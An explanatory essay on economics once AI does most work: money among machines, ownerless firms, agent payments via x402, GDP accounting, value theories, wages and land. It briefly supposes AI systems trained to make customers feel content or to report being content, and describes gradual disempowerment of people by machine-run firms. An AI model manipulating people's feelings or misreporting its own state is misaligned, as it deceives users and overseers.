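Paul Samuelson offered one explanation in 1958. In a simplified version of his model, everyone lives for two periods, growing ten meals when young and none when old. Meals spoil if kept, and the old have nothing to offer the young, so they go hungry. Suppose the old have some paper. If the young expect the next generation to accept it, they will sell five meals for it and buy five meals with it when they are old. But if everyone knew which generation would be the last, its young would refuse the paper. The generation before would then refuse it too, and so on back to the start.

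In a related 1989 model by Nobuhiro Kiyotaki and Randall Wright, traders meet in pairs at random. No two of them want each other's product, so a trader must sometimes accept something she has no use for and trade it away later. She will accept even a worthless token if she expects others to take it.

Whether a firm should accept money depends on how many other firms it expects to accept it. Suppose a firm can make a component at a cost of 1 and sell it for a token, which it can exchange for an input worth 3 if the input's seller accepts tokens. The firm meets such a seller about once every ten months and discounts the future at 5% a month. The token is then worth 2 to the firm if every seller accepts tokens, 1.5 if half do and 0.5 if one in ten does. The firm should take the token only if at least a quarter of sellers would. Universal acceptance and universal refusal are therefore both self-sustaining,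 because in either case each firm does best by doing what the others do.

Samuelson's argument requires only traders who will need something later, so it applies as well to a robot maker that will need energy as to his farmers, who want to eat. Machines might agree on a money more easily than people do, but they might also abandon it faster, because millions of agents running on the same model could all stop accepting it at once.

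This kind of money can last without a government's support. Iraq withdrew a series of banknotes in 1993, but people in the Kurdish north kept using them for a decade with no central bank backing them.

### Taking money because the state does

The German economist Georg Friedrich Knapp argued in 1905 that money is a creation of law, and that it depends most on what the state accepts as payment. Later economists in this tradition, known as chartalists, put more weight on taxes. Anyone who owes the state dollars has to get some, so she will accept them for things she sells. Colonial governments in Africa used this deliberately by charging a tax on each hut, payable in colonial money, so that people had to work for wages or sell crops to pay it.

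Taxes create demand for money but do not determine how much it will buy. A government that prints far more than it collects can still ruin its currency, as Germany's did in 1923.

A state without human taxpayers could keep this system going by taxing firms, as long as it could seize the assets of those that did not pay. The connection to human wants would then depend on how the state spent the money. Suppose firms owe $20 billion a year and the state gives all of it to citizens. A single firm can earn its dollars from other firms, but firms as a group, even ownerless ones, can recover the $20 billion only by selling citizens goods worth that much. If the state instead spent the $20 billion on robots, firms would get their dollars back without selling anything to a person.

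Citizens would therefore need to control the state, and that might be harder if it no longer needed their money. Political scientists have long argued that governments funded by oil are less accountable to their people. Norway is an exception, but it was a democracy before it found oil.

### Taking money because it is useful

Menger, who traced the value of flour to bread, argued in an 1892 essay that traders came to accept whichever goods were easiest to resell, such as cattle or silver, as money, and that no government had to invent the practice. These goods were useful before they became money. The economist Richard Radford described how cigarettes served as money in the German camp where he was a prisoner of war, and how even non-smokers accepted them. As prisoners smoked their stocks, cigarettes became scarce and prices in cigarettes fell, until the next Red Cross delivery raised prices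 again.

When cigarettes serve as money, human wants support their value directly, because someone will eventually smoke them. Machines could instead use a token redeemable for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. A firm that couldn't spend the token could still redeem it and use the electricity to run a motor.

A closed loop of firms could therefore have working money under any of these theories, though chartalism also requires a state that can tax. So the fact that money keeps its value is not evidence that people are benefiting from the economy.

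### A share that never pays

Share prices seem more firmly tied to people, because a share is a claim to future payouts. In the standard formula, its value is

P = D₁/(1 + r) + D₂/(1 + r)² + D₃/(1 + r)³ + …

Here D₁ is what the share pays its owner in the first year, including any money the firm spends buying back shares, and r is the return investors could get elsewhere.

Suppose a firm has $100 of capital per share and earns 10% a year, and investors can also earn 10% elsewhere. The firm reinvests all its earnings until a certain date and pays out all later earnings.

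| Years before payouts begin | Capital per share by then | Value of the share today |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100 |
| 10 | $259 | $100 |
| 50 | $11,739 | $100 |
| 100 | $1,378,061 | $100 |
| Never | Grows without limit | $0 |

A shareholder loses nothing by waiting for payouts as long as they eventually come. If they never come, the share's value under the formula is zero, however large the firm becomes. The whole of a $100 share price would then be a bubble, the part of a price that future payouts do not justify.

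### Resale, takeover and liquidation

She can sell the share, but the buyer will also want a 10% return, so the price has to reach $110 next year and $259 in ten years. Like Samuelson's paper, the share is then backed only by the hope of finding another buyer.

Such a bubble normally cannot last because it must grow as fast as the return investors require. If the economy grows at 3% a year and the bubble at 10%, a bubble that starts at 1% of all wealth will exceed all wealth after about 70 years. Investors who foresaw this would not buy. In Jean Tirole's 1985 model of bubbles among rational investors, a bubble can likewise last only if the economy grows at least as fast as the required return.

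In a closed loop of firms that reinvests everything, the interest rate equals the growth rate, so a bubble could remain the same fraction of all wealth indefinitely. Once people consume part of the output, the interest rate exceeds the growth rate, and the bubble would eventually grow too large for buyers to afford. An unbacked share price is therefore easier to sustain when people consume none of the output.

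This can happen even when the traders aren't people. Automated systems already accounted for between half and two thirds of US share trading in the mid-2010s, according to *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*. Most of the money they traded still belonged to people, who could withdraw it.

The possibility of a takeover explains why shares that pay no dividends have value better than the possibility of resale does. If a firm's shares sold for $20 but its machines could be sold for $100 a share, a buyer could acquire the firm, sell the machines and keep the difference. Competing bidders would push the share price towards $100. The shares are valuable because someone can make the firm pay shareholders, even if nobody has yet done so. Berkshire Hathaway paid only one dividend, in 1967, during the six decades that Warren Buffett ran it. Its shares were not a bubble,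 since the board could have paid out more at any time and sometimes bought shares back.

In the example, a payout of the firm's whole capital is worth $100 today, no matter when it happens. To an investor who does not mind risk, the share is therefore worth $100 times the chance that the firm will ever pay out. If an algorithm runs the firm and its charter blocks takeovers, but there is a 30% chance that a court will one day order it to hand over its capital, the share is worth $30. Shareholders' legal power over firms is therefore a large part of their wealth.

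A single firm can liquidate by selling its assets and distributing the proceeds to its shareholders. If the shareholders of every firm wanted to cash out at once, there would be few buyers left for the machines. In an economy that made only robots and energy, the cash would buy only robots and energy, and shareholders who wanted bread would have to wait until some firm started making it.

### Whether a whole economy can be a bubble

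One reply to Alexander's pointless economy is that an industry serving only itself is a bubble, and would collapse long before enough such industries could form a whole economy.

This confuses prices with production. A bubble bursts when investors stop expecting others to buy, but firms in von Neumann's loop buy robots and energy for their own use, whatever investors expect. If people realised that the firms would never pay them, share prices could fall to zero while every factory kept running.

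A stock market crash would hurt firms that depend on outside money. When the telecoms bubble burst after 2000, companies that had borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable went bankrupt and construction slowed sharply. A closed loop of firms that trade mostly with each other would probably stop in the same way if it grew by selling shares to investors. A loop that paid for its growth out of retained earnings would not need to raise money from the stock market. The risk of a crash is therefore a good reason to doubt that a closed loop would get started, but it gives little reason to expect a mature one to fail.

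### Pricing in energy or computing

If machines did most of the trading, they might use a unit that suited them better than dollars. Pueyo argues that energy could become a common numeraire, the good used to price all others. Minerals that people have scattered through the environment can be recovered by using energy, so with advanced enough technology, a shortage of any mineral would be a shortage of energy. He concedes that energy cannot currently replace many biological resources, such as an overfished species, but expects technology to produce substitutes with the properties buyers want.

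The idea is older than AI. Henry Ford proposed a currency backed by energy in 1921, and the American technocracy movement of the 1930s wanted to replace money with energy certificates.

Any good with a price can serve as a unit, so a robot could be priced at two units of energy instead of $2, but prices quoted this way would not measure the energy used to make things. In the robot economy, making a robot uses 0.4 units of energy directly, plus the energy that went into the 0.4 robots worn out in the process, for a total of about 0.67 units, but a robot costs two units. The difference is the return on the robots and energy that firms tie up in production. Prices would match energy content only if energy were the one scarce input and capital earned no return. Pueyo assumes technology close to its physical limits, which might bring the economy closer to having energy as its one scarce input,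 but his argument does not show that capital would earn no return.

Electricity is also an awkward unit because its value depends on where and when a firm gets it. A kilowatt-hour on a sunny afternoon in Texas is of little use in Tokyo at night, and wholesale prices sometimes drop below zero. A workable energy money would have to specify a place and time of delivery, or average over many places and times.

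Computing is even harder to use as money because its price has fallen quickly for decades, though Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted in 2024 that it would be "the currency of the future". Suppose a unit of computing loses 30% of its value each year compared with other goods. Someone who lends 100 units and gets 100 back ten years later has lost 97% of their value. To earn 5% a year in terms of other goods, she would need annual interest of 50%, paid in computing. Computing could work reasonably well as payment between machines that use it immediately, but it would be a bad way to save.

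### The prediction that money will cease to matter

OpenAI has warned investors that it may be difficult to know what role money will play once AI is generally more capable than people. Elon Musk went further in November 2025, predicting that money would become irrelevant if AI and robotics kept improving, though physical limits on electricity and matter would remain.

Money might matter much less to a household that could get nearly everything it wanted for almost nothing, just as few people in rich countries think about the price of a glass of water. But as long as energy was limited, someone would have to decide whether to send it to a hospital or a robot factory. Firms could bid for it, which requires money or something like it. A central planner could instead allocate it using von Neumann's ratios, without payments, but then power over the planner would matter as much as wealth does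 now. People who stopped caring about money because they had plenty might not notice that firms were outbidding them for nearly everything else.

### Who pays when an agent pays

AI agents already make payments, mostly with dollars that belong to people or companies. Card companies want this to continue. According to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026), Mastercard wants shopping agents to use tokenized versions of their customers' own cards, with substitute numbers in place of the real ones, so the cardholder still pays the bill.

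Payments made by AI agents are still small. Hobart-Williams (2026), in *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions*, reports that Visa processed 281 billion transactions in its latest financial year but did not disclose how many came from agents. Its chief executive, Ryan McInerney, expected agent transactions to remain "very small" over the following year. Research cited by Mastercard puts agents' share of online purchases worldwide at 0.4% by number and 0.2% by value, so the average agent purchase is about half the usual size. PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026) reports that McInerney had said in September that consumers were shopping with AI but not yet letting agents control payments.

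Cards are a poor fit for tiny purchases because a processor may charge 30 cents plus a percentage. Agents that buy data or computing a fraction of a cent at a time can use x402, a system introduced by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. An agent requests something from a website, the site returns a price, and the agent signs a payment. A go-between called a facilitator checks the payment and records it on a blockchain, a shared public ledger.

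*AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes a report in which the analytics firm Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base, Coinbase's blockchain, by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. More than 87% of the payments were for less than ten cents. Developers put money in the agents' wallets, and about 90% of the active wallets that qualified for the count received another deposit within 30 days. If developers stopped making these deposits, the agents would soon stop buying.

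Even this overstates what agents buy. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced 136.7 million x402 payments made on Base between September 2025 and June 2026, worth $44.1 million in total.

| Where the money went | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Back to the same wallet, or around a completely closed group | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| To another wallet in a linked group | 63.8% | 16.8% |
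| To a wallet outside any known group | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Three wallets paid themselves about 27 million times in November 2025 and then stopped within two seconds of one another. In another group, 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to a shared hub, which returned 98% of the money to the wallet that had funded them. Some payments within linked groups may be a company's internal bookkeeping for real customers. But public rankings reward high transaction counts, and inflating the count costs almost nothing because facilitators usually cover the fees. When the largest facilitator began charging in January 2026, payments fell sharply. Ling and colleagues could confirm only $187,861 in payments from outside a seller's group to a service they could name, though the genuine total could be as high as $20 million.

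These circular payments resemble a closed loop of firms, except that the wallets produce nothing. They also appear to serve a human want, the desire to look busy to investors and customers.

In *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026) tried to separate payments by agents from those by ordinary scripts. He started with $52.7 million in x402 payments on three blockchains and removed self-payments, bulk transfers and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million, appeared to come from agents. His test may miss agents that keep buying the same thing at the same price. He estimated agents' spending in 2026 at about $5,000 to $11,000 a month, roughly one to two times what the Stockholm café took in during its first four weeks.

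Hodge also found that 99.6% of the money moved in USDC, a digital token that its issuer, Circle, promises to exchange for a dollar. So even when software buys computing from software, the price is in dollars. The seller accepts the token because Circle will redeem it, and wants the dollar for the usual reasons, such as paying US taxes. Circle can also freeze the USDC in a particular wallet, so an agent that saved in USDC would be easier to stop than one that saved in a cryptocurrency with no issuer.

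*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes that self-funding agents use the cryptocurrency they earn to bid directly for processors and power, in "closed loops" that need no human financial intermediary. But people still receive the coins, because the owners of the processors and power stations accept them to spend or exchange for dollars. The coins could circulate without ever reaching a person only if those businesses had no owners either.

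## How economic value is defined and measured

If one ownerless firm sold another a new processor, statisticians would count the sale as investment. GDP would rise, even if no person ever used the processor or received the money. When statisticians work out GDP from spending, they use this sum:

GDP = household consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports

The international rulebook for such figures is the System of National Accounts. A resolution, the UN Economic and Social Council's *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025), recommends the latest version. The manual's introduction, the United Nations' *Chapter 1*, distinguishes three ways of using a product:

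- Final consumption means that households or the community use a product to satisfy their needs or wants. A family's loaf of bread is an example.
- Intermediate consumption means that producers use it up within the period, as a baker does with flour.
- Gross fixed capital formation, the main part of investment, is what producers spend on things they will use for more than a year, such as an oven, minus what they get for selling such things.

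GDP includes the bread and the oven but not the flour. Needs and wants appear only in the definition of final consumption.

Under these rules, no company except the central bank can be a final consumer. The United Nations' *Chapter 10* makes that exception because the central bank provides services to everyone. When any other company buys electricity or food, statisticians record the purchase as an input or a benefit for its staff. If an AI bought something for itself through a company, they would not record that as final consumption either.

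An AI agent without a company might not count as a producer, because production requires a household or legal entity that controls the process and owns the result. Farmed fish therefore count as output, but fish that grow in the open sea outside any quota do not. By the same rule, robots made by a company with no members would add to GDP, but robots made by a program that no person or company was responsible for would not.

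### From 100 to 1,000

Suppose an economy without government or foreign trade produces 100 a year, of which 70 is consumption and 30 is investment. Some years later it produces 1,000, of which 70 is consumption and 930 is investment. GDP has grown tenfold, but people consume no more than before.

Statisticians routinely warn that GDP does not measure well-being, a limitation acknowledged in the United Nations manual. According to the manual, a better measure in principle is net domestic product, which is GDP minus depreciation and the depletion of natural resources. The United Nations' *Chapter 11* defines depreciation as the fall in the value of fixed assets through wear, normal obsolescence and accidental damage.

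Some kinds of empty growth would not show up in net product. Suppose 10 of the original 30 of investment replaced worn-out machines, so net product was 90. If machines in the larger economy wear out so fast that all 930 of investment goes on replacements, net product falls to 70. But if replacements take a third of investment, as before, net product rises to 690, more than seven times its original level, while people still consume 70.

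In a policy brief, the International Panel on Social Progress (IPSP, 2026) proposes using disposable income adjusted for social transfers in kind alongside GDP. This measure is income after taxes and benefits, plus the value of free services such as schooling. The panel also proposes comparing the incomes of the richer and poorer halves of households.

If firms in the example paid households no more than before, household income would stay at about 70. It would also be about 70 if households owned every firm and had chosen to be paid later, because statisticians count retained earnings as saving by firms. The value of the 930 to people depends on what they eventually get from it.

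### When investment counts as future consumption

Weitzman (1976), in *On the Welfare Significance of National Product in a Dynamic Economy*, showed that net product can measure how much people are able to consume in the long run. Under certain conditions, it equals the constant yearly consumption that, if sustained forever, would have the same present value as the consumption people will actually get.

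For example, a family has capital of 100 and earns 5% a year, so its net product is 5. Each year it consumes an amount equal to 3% of its capital and invests the rest of its earnings. Its consumption starts at 3 and grows by 2% a year, which has a present value of 3 ÷ (0.05 − 0.02) = 100. Consuming 5 every year forever would have a present value of 5 ÷ 0.05, which is also 100. The 2 that the family invests this year lets it consume more later, so it is worth as much to the family as 2 of consumption.

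The result holds because each dollar of net investment raises the next year's net product by the interest rate, *r*. Adding up these increases over all future years gives

Y = r × V + L

Y is today's net product, V is the present value of all future consumption, and r is the interest rate. L is the value that the present value of a future date's net product approaches as that date gets more distant. If people eventually consume enough, L is zero and Y = r × V, which is Weitzman's result. Requiring L to be zero is the same kind of condition that stops a household from saving forever.

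If the family never consumes anything, V is zero. Its net product grows by 5% a year and will exceed 650 a year after a century, but discounting exactly offsets this growth, so L stays at 5.

Ownerless firms cause a milder version of the same error. In the earlier example where these firms started with a tenth of all capital, total capital after a century was 2,149 and net product was about 107 a year. But people owned only 665 of that capital, which would let them consume about 33 a year indefinitely. Net product overstates that sustainable consumption more than threefold. In an economy that pays no wages, multiplying net product by the share of capital that people own corrects the error.

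Weitzman also assumed that technology does not improve by itself. If it does, people can consume more later without investing more now, so net product understates welfare. *On the Welfare Significance of Green Accounting as Taught by Parable* (Weitzman and Löfgren, 1997) extended the theory to progress that makes workers more productive, but this extension would help little if machines did all the work.

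*The Welfare Economic Theory of Green National Accounts* (Dasgupta, 2008) rejects net product as an index of well-being and proposes adding up the value of all capital at shadow prices instead. An asset's shadow price is how much one more unit of it would add to people's well-being, now and later. A robot that never benefits anyone therefore has a shadow price of zero, whatever firms pay for it. This is the right answer, but whoever sets the price must already know that the robot will never benefit anyone.

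### A robot that only firms buy

Economists have long disagreed about what gives things value, and their theories imply different values for a robot in an economy where only firms buy.

David Ricardo argued in 1817 that the relative prices of most goods depend mainly on how much labour it takes to make them, including the labour that went into the tools. Karl Marx used a labour theory to explain profit. If workers' wages buy goods that take six hours to make, but they work for ten, their employer gets the value of the other four hours, which Marx called surplus value. In Marx's theory, there is no surplus value if nobody works, and a robot made without labour at any point in its supply chain has no value.

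The Marxist economist Ernest Mandel concluded that automated firms could make profits only by absorbing surplus value from the rest of the economy. In *Robots and Capitalism*, Morris-Suzuki (1984) argued that they could still get surplus value from designing new technology, but only if they kept innovating. If AI did the designing too, that source would also disappear.

In a reply titled *Robots and Capitalism: A Clarification*, Steedman (1985) denied that an economy without labour must also be without profit. Firms in the robot-and-energy economy employ no one and still earn a return of two thirds on what they spend, which supports him. In a 1998 email to other scholars, the philosopher Chris Arthur accepted that Steedman's numbers were "fine" but called the income quasi-rent rather than profit. The owner of an automated factory would be paid for owning something scarce, as a landlord is,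 although a factory is not a natural resource. But firms could reinvest quasi-rent as easily as profit, so the name doesn't affect whether they can grow.

Green, another Marxist, complained that critics such as Steedman explained prices and profit rates but not the history of capitalism, in which workers labour under the command of capital. His objection is a good reason to read Marx on power in the workplace, but it does not help to price a robot once firms no longer employ workers.

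Menger and the English economist William Stanley Jevons traced value to people's wants instead. Jevons argued in 1871 that the price of a good depends on how useful one more unit of it would be. If an extra robot would bake 1,000 loaves a year, each worth ten cents more to someone than its flour costs, the robot would be worth $100 a year. If people already had all the bread they wanted, it would be worth nothing for baking.

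By this reasoning, the robot, like Bukharin's coal, would be worthless in an economy where only firms buy. But a firm would still pay for it if it added to sales. Economists therefore often value a machine by its marginal product, the extra output it makes possible, and this works whoever buys the output. But if the buyer is another firm, what it will pay depends on what a third firm will pay, and the chain of buyers eventually leads back to the robot maker.

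The Italian economist Piero Sraffa showed in 1960 how to find prices in such a circle. In one of his examples, farmers use 280 quarters of wheat (a quarter is an old measure of grain) and 12 tonnes of iron to grow 400 quarters of wheat. Ironmakers use 120 quarters of wheat and 8 tonnes of iron to make 20 tonnes of iron. The farmers have 120 quarters to spare and need 12 tonnes of iron, so a tonne must cost ten quarters for both industries to continue. If the same inputs produce 575 quarters of wheat, there is a surplus, a tonne of iron costs 15 quarters, and both industries earn a 25% profit.

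In Sraffa's model, some of the wheat feeds workers, but prices would be calculated the same way if it fuelled robots. The model, like von Neumann's, therefore gives a robot a price whether or not people want anything it helps to make.

Sraffa's theory also implies that people's wants could stop affecting the price of machines. He called a good basic if producing every other good requires it, directly or indirectly. Bread is basic if every industry has workers who must eat it. If robots did all the work, bread would no longer be basic. Like a racehorse, it would be something people may want but no industry needs. The cost of bread could then double without changing the price of robots.

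Sraffa's theory explains a robot's price, which is what a buyer gives up to get it. It doesn't explain why anyone would order the robot, because Sraffa took quantities as given. The robot's worth is how much better it makes someone's life. A robot in a closed loop of firms can have a price and be worth nothing to people. An AI system's medical diagnosis might cost almost nothing to copy and still save a life.

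### Value as human flourishing

In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026), of Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, proposes defining a thing's value by its effect on people's lives. Ruan expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do much of the thinking people do for pay, to widen the gap between price and worth.

Under Ruan's flourishing value theory, the value of something is the lasting difference it makes to what people and communities can do and be, compared with what would have happened without it. Its value also depends on who benefits and whether the gain undermines basic rights or harms the planet. A robot that only serves other firms has no value by this definition. If it takes land or energy that people need, its value is negative.

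An AI system's value can depend on the institution that uses it, so the two should be valued together. Ruan imagines two firms that use identical AI agents to halve the human work needed for each unit of output. One lays people off quickly and passes the gains mainly to shareholders. The other retrains staff, shortens their hours and gives them a share of the profit. Ordinary measures of productivity and profit would rank the firms similarly, but Ruan would probably rank the second higher because its workers gain time and security.

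Ruan would record the effects in a value profile for each group of people affected. The profile covers physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being, people's agency (their ability to make and revise their own choices), and how well communities could withstand a shock. It lists these separately because a single total can hide who loses. An institution may add up the effects for a particular decision, but a high total cannot justify pushing anyone below a minimum standard of health, security or freedom.

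For a whole country, Ruan proposes five layers of accounts:

1. GDP and the other existing accounts.
2. A national value profile.
3. A breakdown by group, region and generation that shows who has fallen below a minimum.
4. A record of whether investment in AI has improved people's lives.
5. A balance sheet of risks and of long-term assets such as knowledge, trust and ecosystems.

In the economy that grew from 100 to 1,000, GDP would rise tenfold, but the national value profile might not improve at all. The fourth layer would be the most useful because it would show what people had got from the 930 of investment. It would also be the hardest to compile, since it would require estimating what would have happened without the investment, and a machine built this year might not benefit anyone for decades.

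Ruan keeps GDP as a measure because it helps governments judge how much tax they could raise, how much debt they can carry and whether the economy is in a slump. A government that wanted to tax the machine-building firms would need to know about their 930 of output, even if that output did little for people.

Ruan deliberately gives the theory no formula and leaves measurement for later research. Some items that belong in the accounts are also vague, such as a society's "collective expansion of consciousness", which includes seeing other people's points of view and acting together for the long term.

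### Enough instead of more

Post-growth economists think rich countries should stop treating GDP growth as a goal. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, give three reasons: economic activity uses energy and materials, extra income adds little to well-being once people's needs are met, and growth in rich countries has been slowing.

Growth from 100 to 1,000 would be an extreme case of the energy and materials problem, since it would use a lot of both without making people richer. The slowdown is a weaker argument here, because full automation could speed growth up. Economists also dispute the claim about well-being. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers found in 2013 that life satisfaction rose by a similar amount with each doubling of income, with no sign of a limit. An extra $1,000 could still mean very little to someone already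 rich.

O'Neill and colleagues recommend replacing growth as a goal with satisficing, which means aiming for enough of several things rather than as much as possible of one. They use the economist Kate Raworth's Doughnut, a diagram with two rings. The inner ring marks the minimum people need of things like health and education, and the outer ring marks environmental limits, such as those on climate change and water use. A good economy stays between the two. They say humanity has crossed seven of nine planetary boundaries, while billions of people cannot meet their essential needs.

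O'Neill and colleagues argue that an AI told to keep the world inside the Doughnut would be less dangerous than one told to maximise GDP. This is plausible, because a growth target never gives an AI a reason to stop. But an ownerless firm is more likely to be told to maximise its own growth than GDP, and a new national goal would not change those instructions. A legal cap on energy use, which they also propose, would limit the firm whatever its instructions were, as long as someone could enforce it.

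### Who sets the weights

The total of different kinds of well-being depends on how much weight each one gets. Suppose that, on some scale of well-being, a new data centre gives 900 people 4 points each through higher incomes and takes 20 points each from 100 others through worse health. With equal weights, the net effect is a gain of 1,600 points (3,600 − 2,000), but if health counts double, it is a loss of 400 (3,600 − 4,000).

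Ruan accepts that no formula can supply the weights or the minimum standards, and would leave them to democratic, professional and local decisions. A critic could call this paternalistic, because it lets some people decide what is good for others. Ruan replies that markets are not neutral either, because they favour whoever already has money. People can at least argue about public weights, though a government could choose weights that flattered its own record. Ruan would rely on independent statisticians, rights of appeal and protection for minorities, but concedes that these cannot replace constitutional politics.

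Measures also tend to become less reliable once people have a reason to improve the score, a problem known as Goodhart's law. GDP is fairly resistant to some tricks. The wallets that passed the same money around to inflate their transaction counts would have added almost nothing to GDP, because statisticians subtract what each producer buys from what it sells. But two neighbours who paid each other to look after each other's children would raise GDP without providing any more care, because the accounts include paid childcare but leave out parents' unpaid care.

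Measures of flourishing would probably be easier to manipulate, because much of the evidence comes from asking people how they are. A company could survey its staff just after a bonus, or train a chatbot to make customers feel content. Ruan expects such gaming and recommends changing the indicators periodically, having outsiders audit them and checking quick surveys against slower studies. These precautions would help but make it harder to compare one decade with the next.

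All these measures count human well-being, and some also count the state of the planet. If AI systems had welfare, a closed loop of firms might have value even without people, because its robots could be improving the life of an AI consumer. Ruan does not assume that current systems have welfare or treat independent action in a market as evidence that they do. If better evidence appeared, a separate process would determine whether the measures should include AI systems.

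Counting the welfare of AI programs could change the results enormously. If each copy of a contented program counted as much as a person, a planner who added up welfare might get a higher total by running a million more copies than by feeding a city. The planner would also need a way to tell whether the programs were content. Asking them would not be enough, because a firm could train its systems to say yes.

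## Whether income must still be redistributed

No matter how economists measure value, people need money to buy what firms produce, and most people earn it by working. If AI does most of the work, they will need another source of income, unless wages stay high or the economy grows so rich that a small share of it is enough.

### What a worker would earn

Wages can hold up even if labour's share of income collapses. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that AI can do every kind of work given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, such as energy production. Other work, such as crafts or hospitality, is supplementary. In the model, computers eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. A worker's wage then depends on how much computing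 power her work saves.

Suppose there are 100 workers, each of whom does as much as one unit of computing, and each unit adds $1 to output.

| Units of computing | Output | Total wages | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $200 | $100 | 50% |
| 900 | $1,000 | $100 | 10% |
| 9,900 | $10,000 | $100 | 1% |

Workers earn as much at the end as at the start, but almost all the growth goes to whoever owns the computers.

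The changeover could take years. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10²¹. By those estimates, the computers match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. If their capacity doubled every year, they would need roughly 16 to 23 years to match eight billion brains. The changeover would come sooner if AI could do most jobs with less computing than a brain uses.

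Restrepo also shows that total wages in his model cannot fall below their level before AI. If they did, a group of workers could move to a zone without AI, produce what they used to and earn their old wages. This assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the workers also needed land and energy, they would have to outbid AI firms for them. Restrepo accepts this, but replies that AI would help to expand the supply of both, and that wages and land rents combined would still rise. Workers who own no land could still lose income.

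The guarantee also covers only the total, so a radiologist could lose most of her pay while a nurse gained. If computing is plentiful and progress depends on new software, a skilled worker's wage drops suddenly when AI can do the last task that only people with her skill could do.

### A taste for human work

Labour's share might stay high if people want some things only from other people. The economist Philip Trammell gives an example in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). A person's satisfaction depends on the machine-made goods she has, K, and the human services she enjoys, L:

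satisfaction = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machine-made goods can give her up to ten units of satisfaction, and human services only one. But each extra machine-made good adds less than the last, and machines can multiply while the number of workers stays the same. If L stays at 1 and prices reflect how much people want one more of each thing, labour's share of spending changes like this:

| Machine-made goods per person | Labour's share of spending |
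|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

People end up spending nearly all their money on concerts and the like, because everything else has become so cheap.

Trammell doubts this will happen, because machines that can do research could keep inventing new things to want. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would one day spend almost everything on songs, since nobody wants endless horses, cheese and yurts. The prediction would have failed because people invented cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace. Concerts also take time, and a human performer might have to compete with far better entertainment for the same evening. And some buyers, such as governments in an arms race, never have enough machine-made goods.

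The history of singing is good evidence that a taste for human performance does not come to dominate an economy. In the United States, wages in arts, entertainment and recreation are less than 0.6% of GDP. Even if labour's share of income stayed high, a few famous performers might collect most of it.

### Piketty's argument with robots

Trammell was partly answering critics of *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell's essay with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The essay revives the French economist Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality of wealth keeps growing unless something stops it. A common reply to Piketty was that capital earns less as it accumulates, because there are too few workers to use it and they can ask for more pay. Returns need not fall this way if robots can do the work. Rich families could then keep reinvesting at a high return, and people who depended on wages would fall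 further behind.

Wealth is already much more concentrated than income. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is zero if everyone has the same amount and one if a single person has everything. In the United States, the coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares, according to figures from Trammell and Patel cited in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026).

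The critics replied that human workers might stay scarce and valued for being human, which would keep the brake working. In a later essay, Trammell grants that this could slow the fall in labour's share, but not that it would prevent it. A different objection is that none of this matters much if growth makes even the poorest people rich.

### A tiny share of a vast economy

Nick Bostrom's claim that a tiny share of a vast economy would be a fortune doesn't hold for land, because machines can't make more of it.

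Suppose people spend $100 in total, $10 of it on land, and hold all the land. Total spending then rises a hundredfold to $10,000, but people's income rises only tenfold to $1,000, and ownerless firms spend the other $9,000. If people and firms each spend a tenth of their money on land, people account for $100 of the $1,000 spent on land and hold a tenth of the land.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
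| Total spending | $100 | $10,000 |
| People's income | $100 | $1,000 |
| All spending on land | $10 | $1,000 |
| People's spending on land | $10 | $100 |
| People's share of the land | 100% | 10% |

People can buy ten times as much of any good whose price has not changed, but land costs a hundred times as much as before. To keep all their land, they would have to spend their entire income.

Food is somewhere in between, because land is only part of its cost. Suppose food used to take a tenth of a family's income, and land made up a fifth of the cost of food. If farmers' methods and other costs stayed the same, food would become about 21 times as expensive. A family whose income had risen tenfold could eat as before by spending 21% of its income on food. A family whose income had not risen could afford less than half its former diet, even if it bought nothing else.

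In practice, farmers would respond by using less land per meal, for example by building greenhouses. This is easier if energy is cheap and harder if firms are competing for energy too. In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, Salvador Pueyo cites biofuels' role in recent famines as a sign that other uses can crowd out food.

Growth therefore removes the need for redistribution only for people whose incomes grow with it. Restrepo's workers still earned $100 after output rose from $200 to $10,000. If they owned nothing, they would be in the second family's position.

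### Relative and absolute disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) has names for the two families' situations. Under relative disempowerment, people may be rich and getting richer, but they direct less and less of what the economy does. Under absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is producing more than ever.

Rising prices for land, energy and raw materials are one route to absolute disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that markets might stop maintaining the supply chains people depend on, because serving machines pays better. This seems unlikely as long as people's total spending is growing. An insulin factory needs enough customers to cover its costs, whether those customers account for most of GDP or a thousandth of it. But the factory could still close if other firms outbid it for electricity.

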